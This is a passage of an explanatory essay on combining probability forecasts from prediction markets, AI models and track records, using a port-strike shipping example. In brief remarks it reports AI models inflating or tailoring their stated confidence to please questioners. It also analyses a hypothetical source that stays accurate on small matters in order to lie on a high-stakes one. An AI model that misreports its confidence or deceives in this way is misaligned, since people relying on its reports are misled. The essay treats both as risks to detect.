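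A slope correction leaves 50% unchanged, so it can't by itself reverse the freight decision, where the threshold is 50%. It matters more when the threshold is low. Suppose the shipping company could insure against the $200,000 loss for $10,000. The insurance is worthwhile if the chance of a strike is above 5%, so at a market price of 6 cents the agent would buy it. Bürgi and colleagues' line turns 6 cents into 4.5%, which makes the expected loss $9,000, and the agent should decline. The lowest price on Kalshi is one cent, so prices there can't be accurate for events with probabilities far below 1%.

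### Which markets forecast best?

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, welcomed the result from a million questions with "Can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration alone doesn't show how much information a market's prices contain. Differences between subjects support this objection. Political prices were the worst calibrated of Le's six Kalshi categories, yet they had the best Brier score, at 0.119. The Princeton thesis reports that Polymarket prices reduced the Brier score by 57% in politics and 26% in sports, compared with always forecasting the base rate.

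Kalshi's own study gives a similar ranking, according to *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026), an August article on the news site Semafor. Accuracy was highest for elections and economic indicators, and lower for sports and for "mentions" markets, where traders bet on which words Donald Trump will say. The average Brier score was 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Kalshi's researchers used public data, but the company has an interest in the result because it is trying to win over institutional investors. The scores also make the exchange look better than it is, because the outcome is often almost known by closing time and many contracts are long shots. A source that gives 2% to each of a hundred events, two of which happen, also scores 0.02, even though it can't distinguish the two that happen from the rest.

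Evidence on Kalshi's accuracy for economic indicators also comes from outside the company. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices with surveys and other market-based forecasts and concluded that the prices are a valuable benchmark. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) reports that Kalshi had a perfect record of predicting Federal Reserve rate decisions the day before each one.

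For elections, how well prediction markets do against other forecasts depends on the race and the date. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives average Brier scores for 56 state and district contracts in the 2024 presidential election. Polymarket scored 0.040 and Kalshi 0.041, ahead of the statistical models of The Economist (0.046) and FiveThirtyEight (0.053). In the 2026 midterms, a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the race, then moved ahead near Election Day as the polls became outdated. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, reports scores of 0.086 for its own human forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on the day before the vote, but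 this comparison covers only 16 races on one night.

Clinton and Huang studied every political market on Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. DL News reports that the exchanges priced the same contracts differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. A Kalshi spokesman replied that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". The study's findings are compatible with the good scores for state contracts, because two exchanges can be about equally accurate on average even if much of their daily movement is noise. The findings give an agent a reason to check a second exchange before reacting to a sudden move on the first, but no reason to adjust a 5%, 70% or 95% price in either direction.

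### Thin and missing markets

Markets are deepest on topics people like to bet on, but agents often need forecasts on other topics. Sports make up two-thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data. The median contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data had $8,982 staked on it.

Market prices can be inaccurate when few people trade. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the 2024 election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $47.5 million for the state presidential contracts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports a Brier score of 0.241 for the House prices, barely better than giving every candidate 50%. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 on the same districts and did better than Kalshi in 20 of them.

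Disease markets have done badly as well. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that a standard statistical model using only past case counts beat Polymarket's measles prices in every month they tested. Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything*, by contrast, includes measles counts among the risks that prediction markets are well suited to tracking. When Dudley and Magdaleno mixed the market's forecast of flu hospitalisations with the combined forecast published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the mix with the best Brier score gave the market a weight of zero. In the first flu market, traders had put 7.8% of the probability on totals below the number already reported, which is impossible for a cumulative count. The study covers only 16 flu markets in a single season. Weekly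 trading volume was $15,000 to $25,000, and other exchanges offered few or no such contracts.

More money alone might not fix this. Bürgi and colleagues found the favourite–longshot bias at every level of trading volume, though it was strongest in the thinnest fifth of markets. Decker found that when Polymarket traders won a bet by luck and put the winnings into other markets they followed, the extra money had no short-run effect on accuracy. Thin disease markets may need expertise in epidemiology more than extra money.

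There may be no contract for the port strike. Even if there is one, none of these studies gives a separate slope for labour disputes. Le's model also predicts poorly for subjects left out of its fitting, so the agent shouldn't use the political slope just because a union is involved. The overall Polymarket slope is a more cautious choice, and it changes the estimate only from 70% to 72%. If the best offers to buy and sell are 66 and 74 cents, that correction is smaller than the uncertainty about the price.

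## How far can other models' forecasts and confidence scores be trusted?

The meaning of the second model's 85% depends on what the agent asked. If it asked for the chance of a strike, 85% is a forecast. If it asked whether the union has filed a strike notice and the model answered "yes, 85% sure", the number is the model's confidence in its own answer, and the agent must still work out the chance of a strike. Suppose strikes follow 60% of disputes with a notice and 10% of those without. The chance of a strike is then 53% (0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.1). Rerouting is still worthwhile, but the expected loss from staying on course is $105,000 instead of $170,000.

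A model can also estimate how likely its next action, or its whole task, is to succeed. Success depends partly on how websites, databases and people respond. Lin and colleagues point out that examining the model can't reveal this part of the uncertainty.

### Three ways to get a confidence score

The simplest way to get a confidence score from another model is to ask for one. This works with any model and takes very little effort, but the scores tend to be too high, and Lin and colleagues report that training on human preferences can make this worse. Models can also adapt their stated confidence to what the questioner seems to want, so "confirm that the union has filed notice" may get a higher score than "has the union filed notice?" Asking for reasons is only a partial check, because a model can write a plausible justification that omits what actually produced the answer.

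A second method uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. These measure how likely the wording was, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model that is certain of the capital of France might split its probability evenly between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and each would score only 33%. Longer answers also tend to score lower. One way around this is to show the model its own answer and read off the probability that its next word is "True". Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and others in which large models could judge their own answers this way.

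The third method asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. It needs no special access, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model learned an outdated expiry date for the dockworkers' contract, all ten samples may repeat it. In forecasting, agreement can also overstate the probability of an event. A model that gives a strike a 60% chance might answer "yes" ten times out of ten, so the agent should ask for a probability each time and average the results.

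Agreement is harder to define for actions. Lin and colleagues give the example of two different database queries that return the same result. Identical requests can also return different results if the data changes between them.

### Forecasting against the market

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten leading models' forecasts on 150 Kalshi contracts at five points in each contract's life. The models didn't see the market price. The table shows two of the models' Brier scores with web search, divided by the market's score at the same moment. A value below 1 means the model beat the price.

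| When, or at what price | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models that beat the market, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | 0.83 | 0.92 | 4 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Halfway | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Three quarters of the way | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Just before closing | 1.83 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Price of 40–60% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 7 |
| Price of 30–40% or 60–70% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 2 |
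| Price of 10–30% or 70–90% | 1.19 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Price below 10% or above 90% | 1.69 | 2.07 | 0 |

Models did best early in a market and when its price was close to 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades, so a model with web search can find public information that the price doesn't yet include. They give no margins of error, and half of the contracts had less than about $35,000 in trades.

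The ratios in the last row make the models look worse than they are. If a market at 95% and a model at 90% both forecast an event that happens, the model's Brier score is four times the market's, but the forecasts are only five points apart and would lead to the same freight decision. Large disagreements matter more. When Claude differed from the price by over 20 points, it won 81% of the time on contracts priced at 40–60%, but only 20% on those below 10% or above 90%. The strike contract, at 70%, is on the edge of the range where only two of the ten models beat the market, both by less than 10%.

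Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found a similar weakness near settlement. In Prophet Arena, their benchmark of 1,367 events from live prediction markets, the models adjusted to late information more slowly than the market did, even though they received current prices along with news.

Newer AI systems forecast better. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system had also passed them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on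 a statistical adjustment for the different questions.

ForecastBench also shows its entrants the market price, so a good score doesn't mean that a system could have done without it. Its scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, gives 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed the market questions as of August 11:

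| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Submitting the displayed price unchanged | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The baseline models barely did better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they would have scored higher by copying it. Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The entries were at a disadvantage in that comparison because it used prices ten days newer than the ones in the prompts. But even against the older prices, 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price. The best systems probably add something to a market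 price, but an agent would do worse if it replaced the price with most systems' forecasts.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI forecast anchored to market data will move whenever the market does, including when the market overreacts. An agent that already has the market price should therefore treat only the model's adjustment to that price as new information.

In the most recent comparison with humans, ten professional forecasters and 274 AI bots answered the same questions on Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. They still beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points, so the best bots' results are a poor guide to how well an arbitrary bot forecasts.

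### Confidence during long tasks

Models are less reliable when they predict their own success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 coding tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve.

In a second experiment, each model saw a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT 4.1 stayed overconfident and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made money, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. Barkan and colleagues found that all of the models chose sensibly given their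 own estimates, but the estimates were too high. This suggests that an agent should correct such an estimate before applying its usual decision rule.

A model's estimates don't necessarily improve as it works. In a third experiment, models worked on software problems and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start.

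Lin and colleagues found the same drift in newer tests. On questions that required several searches, one open model's estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Averaging over all steps hides most of this drift because the errors partly cancel. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly but was overconfident throughout, by 25 points early on and 61 points late, though the late figure is based on only 13 estimates.

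In simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the stated probabilities of either open model tested. Successful runs usually finished early, so a run still going at step 41 was probably failing, but the models' estimates didn't reflect this. One model was less likely to succeed when it was more confident. Both models were also about 85% confident, on average, in the action that turned out to be their first mistake. They often recovered, but at most 10% of runs with a mistake succeeded, because the recovery had used up too many steps.

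### Five steps at 90%

Even calibrated confidence in each step says little about the whole task. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the toss of one coin. If both succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. A confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated in both cases, and multiplying the two gives 25%, which is wrong in both. For two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the correct formula includes the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

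P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a task has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and any failure ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the task succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if no two ever fail together, 50%. Overconfidence also compounds. If each stated 90% is really 80%, five independent steps all succeed only 33% of the time.

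Lin and colleagues' experiments show both effects, which can work in opposite directions. In chains of four questions, calibration errors of 16 to 20 points per step grew to between 36 and 53 points when the researchers multiplied the stated confidences. In one model's household tasks, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them all without an error, but 62% of runs did so because success at one step made success at the next more likely.

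### What a hand-off loses

An agent can do these calculations only if each step's uncertainty reaches it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LProp* that when one agent passes on a result without its uncertainty, the next may treat a guess as a fact. Suppose five models work in sequence to find out whether the dockworkers' union has filed notice. Each is right 90% of the time if its input is right, and each passes only its answer to the next. The last model reports with 90% confidence that the union has filed notice, but that figure covers only its own step. If the agent takes the 90% at face value, it calculates a 55% chance of a strike, using the same strike rates as before, and reroutes the cargo. But all five steps are right only 59% of the time. If any error makes the conclusion false, the chance of a strike is 40%, and the cargo should stay on course.

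Passing along the combined 59% would fix that decision, but a single score still leaves out how likely each alternative is. If a model reports with 70% confidence that the union's contract expires on June 30, and the agent then learns that this date is wrong, it needs to know whether the other 30% was mostly on July 31 or spread over the whole year.

Shi and colleagues built LProp, which passes on a set of candidate answers, each with its probability and a compressed copy of the model's internal state. The receiver revises these as new evidence arrives. In tests on four sets of questions, LProp gave more correct final answers and corrected more of the initial errors than passing on probabilities alone or a short text summary. The tests used only models of seven or eight billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's internals and has to be fitted to each model separately, so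 an agent that queries another company's model can't use it. The closest substitute is to ask for the main candidate answers, with a probability and the supporting evidence for each, though this makes the message longer.

### What to ask about a score

Before using the second model's 85%, the agent should find out whether the number is one stated estimate or an average of several, whether it covers the whole chain of work or only the last step, and whether the model had seen the market price or searched the web. Often nobody will have published this. Dominus found that one anonymous ForecastBench entry had 67% of its forecasts within half a point of the market price, but this doesn't show whether the system copied the price. In Lee and colleagues' tests, web search improved every model's overall score but made seven of the ten models worse on political questions.

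The agent should also check which kinds of questions the model's record covers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market in sports and macroeconomics, but all ten models lost to it in politics and finance. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters equal to the best humans on standard questions, but regards conditional questions as an open challenge. "How likely is a strike if the employers withdraw their offer?" is a conditional question. A good record on coding tasks or trivia is even weaker evidence that a model can forecast port disputes.

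The agent should check whether the model has changed since it was tested. Cassi AI revised how its system gathers and organises information between January and July 2026. A provider might also replace a large model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, and Lin and colleagues warn that the smaller model may not be as well calibrated. Changes usually bring improvement, so an old record can also be too pessimistic. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the median member of the public fell from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench in about a year as AI systems overtook them. Scores from different dates may not be comparable even if the forecaster stays the same. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed since July 2024, because the questions in the pool had become harder and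 the scale had shifted with them.

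## How should a source's track record set the discount?

From a source's past forecasts, an agent can work out how to translate its numbers and whether the translated numbers are worth having. Foster and Hart's two-part split of the Brier score separates the two. An older split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

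To calculate the parts, the agent groups the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is Foster and Hart's calibration score, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of events that happened and the overall share f, and higher is better. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which depends only on the questions.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits a source's average squared error into two terms. If the source assigns probability p to each event in a group and a share q of them happen, its average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the group's contribution to reliability. Averaged over all groups, the second term equals uncertainty minus resolution, which Foster and Hart call refinement.

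For the miscalibrated source in the earlier table of port disputes, reliability is 0.03, resolution 0.04 and uncertainty 0.21. A source beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, so this one beats it only narrowly. Relabelling fixes only reliability, so the agent should choose sources mainly by resolution and use reliability to set the correction.

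Small samples give poor estimates of both terms. Suppose a perfectly calibrated source has made 30 forecasts, three each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Chance alone would give it an average reliability term of about 0.056, almost twice that of the miscalibrated source. Using fewer, wider groups reduces this problem.

### Comparing sources on the same questions

A source can get a good Brier score by answering easy questions. A source that says 10% for events that happen 5% of the time gets an average score of 0.05, while one that correctly says 50% for disputes that are truly 50–50 gets 0.25. The second score is five times worse, even though the first source's probabilities are twice as high as they should be.

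Dividing each score by the score of a base-rate forecast doesn't make scores on different questions comparable. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the average Brier score, whatever the question. That is 4% of the base-rate score where it rains on half of all days, but 11% where it rains on one day in ten. MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

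The remedy is to compare sources question by question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) standardizes scores within each question by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. A forecast made the day before a strike deadline is also easier than one made a month earlier, so *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the crowd median at that moment. The shipping agent could make a similar comparison by saving the market price whenever it asks the second model for a forecast.

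### How little a short record proves

Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores more than skill does at first. MacKay compares a forecaster who says 60% with one who knows that the true probability is 50%. The error worsens the first forecaster's score by 0.01 per question on average, but luck moves that score by 0.1 in either direction on each question. The first forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

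True probabilities are never known in practice, so MacKay also gives a test for comparing two forecasters. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, luck alone can produce a difference between their average scores with a standard deviation of at most δ/√N after N questions. Suppose the market and the second model typically differ by 15 points, as they do on the port strike. After 30 questions, the agent would need a gap of about 0.055 between their average scores, or two standard deviations, to rule out luck with reasonable confidence. MacKay won a World Cup tournament of 64 matches by 0.002, ahead of a department head who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and admits that this was probably luck.

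Calibration takes just as long to check. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a source's 70% means 70% or 60%. It will accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated source and wants an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated one. The number of settled questions it needs is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 172

Only forecasts of about 70% count towards this total. If the source gives such a forecast one time in ten, the agent needs about 1,700 settled questions to collect enough of them. To tell 70% from 65%, the agent needs about 680 settled forecasts of about 70%.

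The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If a common cause, such as a national wave of strikes, gives every pair of outcomes a correlation of 0.05, then 172 questions carry as much information as 18 independent ones.

An agent usually has to act long before it has that much data. Suppose a source has made 30 forecasts of 70%, and 18 of the events happened. That is 60%, but if the source were calibrated, 18 or fewer would still happen 16% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the result only doubles the odds that the source's 70% means 60%. If the agent first thought the two readings equally likely, it should now treat 70% as roughly 63%.

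### Shrinking toward similar sources

Most sources can give more than two readings, so a more general method is to estimate the source's calibration slope and then pull that estimate toward the average slope of similar sources, which statisticians call shrinkage.

Suppose the true slopes of similar sources vary around an average m with variance τ². A slope measured on n questions has its own sampling variance, σ²/n. If both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each number by the inverse of its variance, which gives:

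shrunk slope = (n × measured slope + k × m) / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

The prior weight k is the number of questions the average counts for. It is large when similar sources perform about equally well, because an unusual result is then probably noise.

Suppose the exchange that lists the strike contract has settled 30 labour contracts, and a slope of 0.6 fits them best. Used without shrinkage, that slope turns the market's 70% into 62%. Shrinking it toward an average slope of 1.0 with a prior weight of 50 gives (30 × 0.6 + 50 × 1.0)/80 = 0.85, which turns 70% into 67%. The table shows what happens if the measured slope stays at 0.6 as more contracts settle.

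| Settled contracts | Shrunk slope | What 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 70% |
| 30 | 0.85 | 67% |
| 200 | 0.68 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 63% |

If most of those 30 prices were near 30% or 70%, the measured slope has a standard error of about 0.45, so a true slope of 1.0 would not be surprising. A prior weight of 50 then implies that the slopes of similar exchanges have a standard deviation of about 0.35. An agent with data on several exchanges can estimate this standard deviation instead of guessing it.

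The comparison group can affect the discount as much as the source's own record does. Market-wide data support an average slope near 1 for exchanges. The average is probably lower for AI models that state their own confidence. If it were 0.7, the same 30 questions would give a slope of 0.66, and a stated probability of 70% would be discounted to 64%.

### Learning weights while acting

An agent that uses the same sources repeatedly can adjust their weights as results arrive. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, imagine a gambler who lets his friends bet for him and divides each race's stake among them according to how well they have done. Their algorithm, Hedge, works like this:

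1. Give each of N sources an equal weight.
2. Divide each weight by the total, and average the forecasts using these shares.
3. When the outcome is known, calculate each source's loss, a number from 0 to 1 such as its squared error.
4. Multiply each source's weight by e^(−η × loss), then return to step 2.

The learning rate η controls how quickly the weights change. Weighted equally at first, the agent's own forecast of 40%, the market's 70% and the second model's 85% average to 65%. If the dockworkers strike, their losses are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.02 respectively. At a learning rate of 0.3, this one result barely changes the weights, which move from a third each to 31%, 34% and 35%.

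Hedge limits regret, which is the agent's total loss minus that of the source that turns out to be best. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that with N sources and learning rate η, regret over T questions is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term is large if the agent learns too slowly, and the second if it overreacts. Setting η = √(8 ln N/T) makes the terms equal and gives a limit of √(T ln N/2). This limit holds for any outcomes, even if an adversary picks them.

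Always following the source with the best record so far has no such guarantee. De Rooij and colleagues give an example with two sources whose losses alternate, so that whichever is ahead does badly next. An agent that follows the leader loses almost every round, and its regret is about T/2. When the sources' quality is stable, however, following the leader works very well, often better than Hedge. De Rooij and colleagues also developed AdaHedge for agents that don't know T in advance. It sets the learning rate as it goes.

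The Brier score allows a much stronger guarantee. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, proved that a forecaster can keep its regret within a constant, however many questions there are. Their constant is ln N, but they count the squared error on both outcomes, which doubles the score, so on the scale used above it is (ln N)/2.

| Questions | Sources | Hedge's limit, per question | Vovk and Zhdanov's limit, per question |
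|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.074 | 0.0055 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.0023 |

Hedge's limit after 100 questions is too loose to be very useful, since a ten-point error adds only 0.01 to the loss. Vovk and Zhdanov's algorithm does better, partly because it learns faster. After one strike, the agent's own share would fall from 33% to 21%. The algorithm also replaces the plain average with a formula that limits the loss under either outcome, which gives 63% for the first forecast instead of 65%.

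The weighting method's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker in a test on odds for 6,473 football matches and 10,087 tennis matches, even though some bookmakers did poorly and the best one kept changing. The results looked the same when the weights were held fixed during simultaneous matches, which matters for an agent with many unsettled contracts.

These guarantees are relative to the best source, so they offer little protection if every source is bad. An agent can guard against this by adding corrected versions of each source, such as the market price with slopes of 0.6 and 0.85. Going from three sources to nine raises Vovk and Zhdanov's limit only from 0.55 to 1.10 in total, however many questions there are.

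Some sources give probabilities for only some questions. A labour-news service, for example, might cover only port disputes. Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied this case in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. One simple solution, described in *MetaCURL* (2024), is to treat a source that gave no probability as if it had given the weighted average of those that did. Regret relative to that source is then zero on the questions it skipped, and the usual limit applies to the questions it answered. Specialisation is common among language models. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) reports that no model was best more than a third of the time, and chooses a model for each prompt.

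Other sources change in reliability. Hedge counts old errors as heavily as new ones, so a source that was bad for years needs a long time to recover. Suppose its share of the total weight has fallen to one in a million, and it then improves until its squared error is 0.05 lower than its rivals' on every question. At a learning rate of 2, it needs about 138 questions to reach a share of half. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's Fixed Share redistributes a small fraction of the total weight after every question. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits it as the first method to let the best source change. If three sources split 3% equally, none can fall below 1%, and the improved source reaches half in under 30 questions. The drawback is that bad sources always keep some weight.

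*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (Neuteboom, 2020) describes another approach, in which the agent runs several copies of the learning algorithm, each using only data from after its own starting date, and learns which copy to follow. Starting a new copy on every question would mean running 1,000 copies by question 1,000, but a scheme with intervals of doubling length needs only ten.

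### Cooke's test questions

When outcomes take years to arrive, an agent can't learn from them as it goes. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, tests experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the experts usually give three values for each unknown quantity, such as the length of a strike in days. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first value, 50% for the second and 95% for the third. If an expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

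The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much as the expert being scored. With 20 test questions, an expert whose answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in the four ranges gets a perfect score of 1. An overconfident expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 gets 0.006. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If the overconfident expert's information score were twice the other expert's, the overconfident expert would still get only about 1% of the weight.

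Experts often do badly on these tests. In 33 studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. Cooke's weights beat simple averaging in 44 of the 45 cases that Cooke and Goossens examined. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that Cooke and Goossens judged the results by Cooke's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Later tests that set the weights on some questions and scored them on others still favoured Cooke's method, though its calibration was worse on the new questions.

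Calleo cites two other objections, that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule and that the weights depend heavily on which test questions are chosen. Defenders reply to the first that the combined score is proper in the long run with a suitable cut-off. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

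Calleo objects that test questions often share a cause. If oil prices jump unexpectedly, a calibrated expert can miss on every question about oil. In simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions above counted as 12 independent ones, the overconfident expert's score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.058, increasing the expert's weight before the cut-off almost tenfold.

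*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. It replaces Cooke's calibration test with a proper score, the average logarithm of the probability each model gave to the correct answer, and sets separate weights for each subject. With seven models of mixed quality on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the weighted panel answered 87.8% of questions correctly, versus 83.8% with equal weights. The best single model got 88.0%, so the main benefit was avoiding the weaker models.

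With five test questions per subject, one overall weight for each model did better than separate weights by subject (86.5% against 85.9%). With 50 per subject, the separate weights did better (87.4% against 86.8%). This is the same trade-off as in shrinkage, so an agent could likewise pull each subject's weight toward the model's overall weight.

### Records that mislead

All of these methods assume that the record is complete. Suppose a source gave a 70% probability to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happened. If it deletes 14 of its forecasts for the 40 events that didn't happen, 60 of the remaining 86 events happened, and the source looks well calibrated. An agent can guard against this by saving every forecast on receipt, before anyone knows the outcome.

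Deleting whole sources has a similar effect. Someone could open 1,024 accounts, give each a different sequence of predictions for ten disputes, and later show only the account that got all ten right. Honest leaderboards have a milder version of the problem. Among 100 equally good forecasters who each differ from the crowd by about ten points, the luckiest will score up to about 0.025 better than average after 100 questions. The agent should shrink a winner's score toward the average or test the winner on new questions.

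A record may also belong to an older version of a model that the provider has since updated under the same name. Detecting a modest change in calibration would take hundreds of settled questions, but detecting a change in the answers is much faster because it requires no outcomes. The agent can ask a fixed set of questions every week, with the same background material, and look for shifts larger than the usual variation. After a change, it can give the old record less weight. Suppose the old version had a slope of 0.9 on 200 questions and the new one has a slope of 0.4 on ten. Weighting every question equally gives 0.88, while counting the old record as 20 questions gives 0.73.

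The hardest case is a source that is honest on small matters so that the agent will believe it on a large one. In the closest experiment, Zheng and Zhang added five artificial models to a panel of three real ones. The artificial models were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, equal weights gave 67% accuracy, one overall weight per model gave 85%, and separate weights for each subject gave 89%. The subject weights worked because the test questions included economics. But if a source lies only when the stakes are high, and no past question had high stakes, its record contains no evidence of the problem.

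Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the second model's operator is waiting to tell one profitable lie. An honest operator and a patient liar would produce the same thousand accurate forecasts about small matters, so the record leaves that chance at 5%. The model then puts the chance of a strike at 85%. A liar who wants the cargo rerouted would certainly report a number that high, while an honest operator might do so in 10% of disputes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the operator is lying rises to 34%. If the agent would estimate 80% knowing the forecast was honest, and keep its own estimate of 40% knowing it was dishonest, it should settle on about 66%. For a large decision, the discount should therefore depend on what the source's operator stands to gain as well as on the record.

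## How should several signals be combined when their errors overlap?

The simplest way to combine the agent's own 40%, the market's 70% and the second model's 85% is the linear pool, which averages the probabilities. With equal weights it gives 65%. The logarithmic pool instead averages the log-odds, which gives 0.73, and converts that back to a probability of 67%.

Both answers are far too low if the three estimates come from separate evidence. The agent should then add the log-odds, as it would with two sources, but remove the shared 30% base rate twice instead of once:

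−0.41 (agent) + 0.85 (market) + 1.73 (second model) − 2 × (−0.85) (base rate) = 3.87

That is a 98% chance of a strike. Rerouting at $100,000 is worthwhile whether the chance is 65%, 67% or 98%. If rerouting cost $160,000, the threshold would be 80%, and the decision to reroute would depend on the method used.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates the difference with a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely. Someone who sees it land heads once should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two people see separate flips that both land heads, their combined evidence makes the probability 3/4, but if they saw the same flip, it is still 2/3. Each person reports 2/3 in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the reports alone which answer is right.

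### What each average preserves

If every source says 70%, both pools give 70%. With positive weights, neither can give an answer outside the range of the forecasts.

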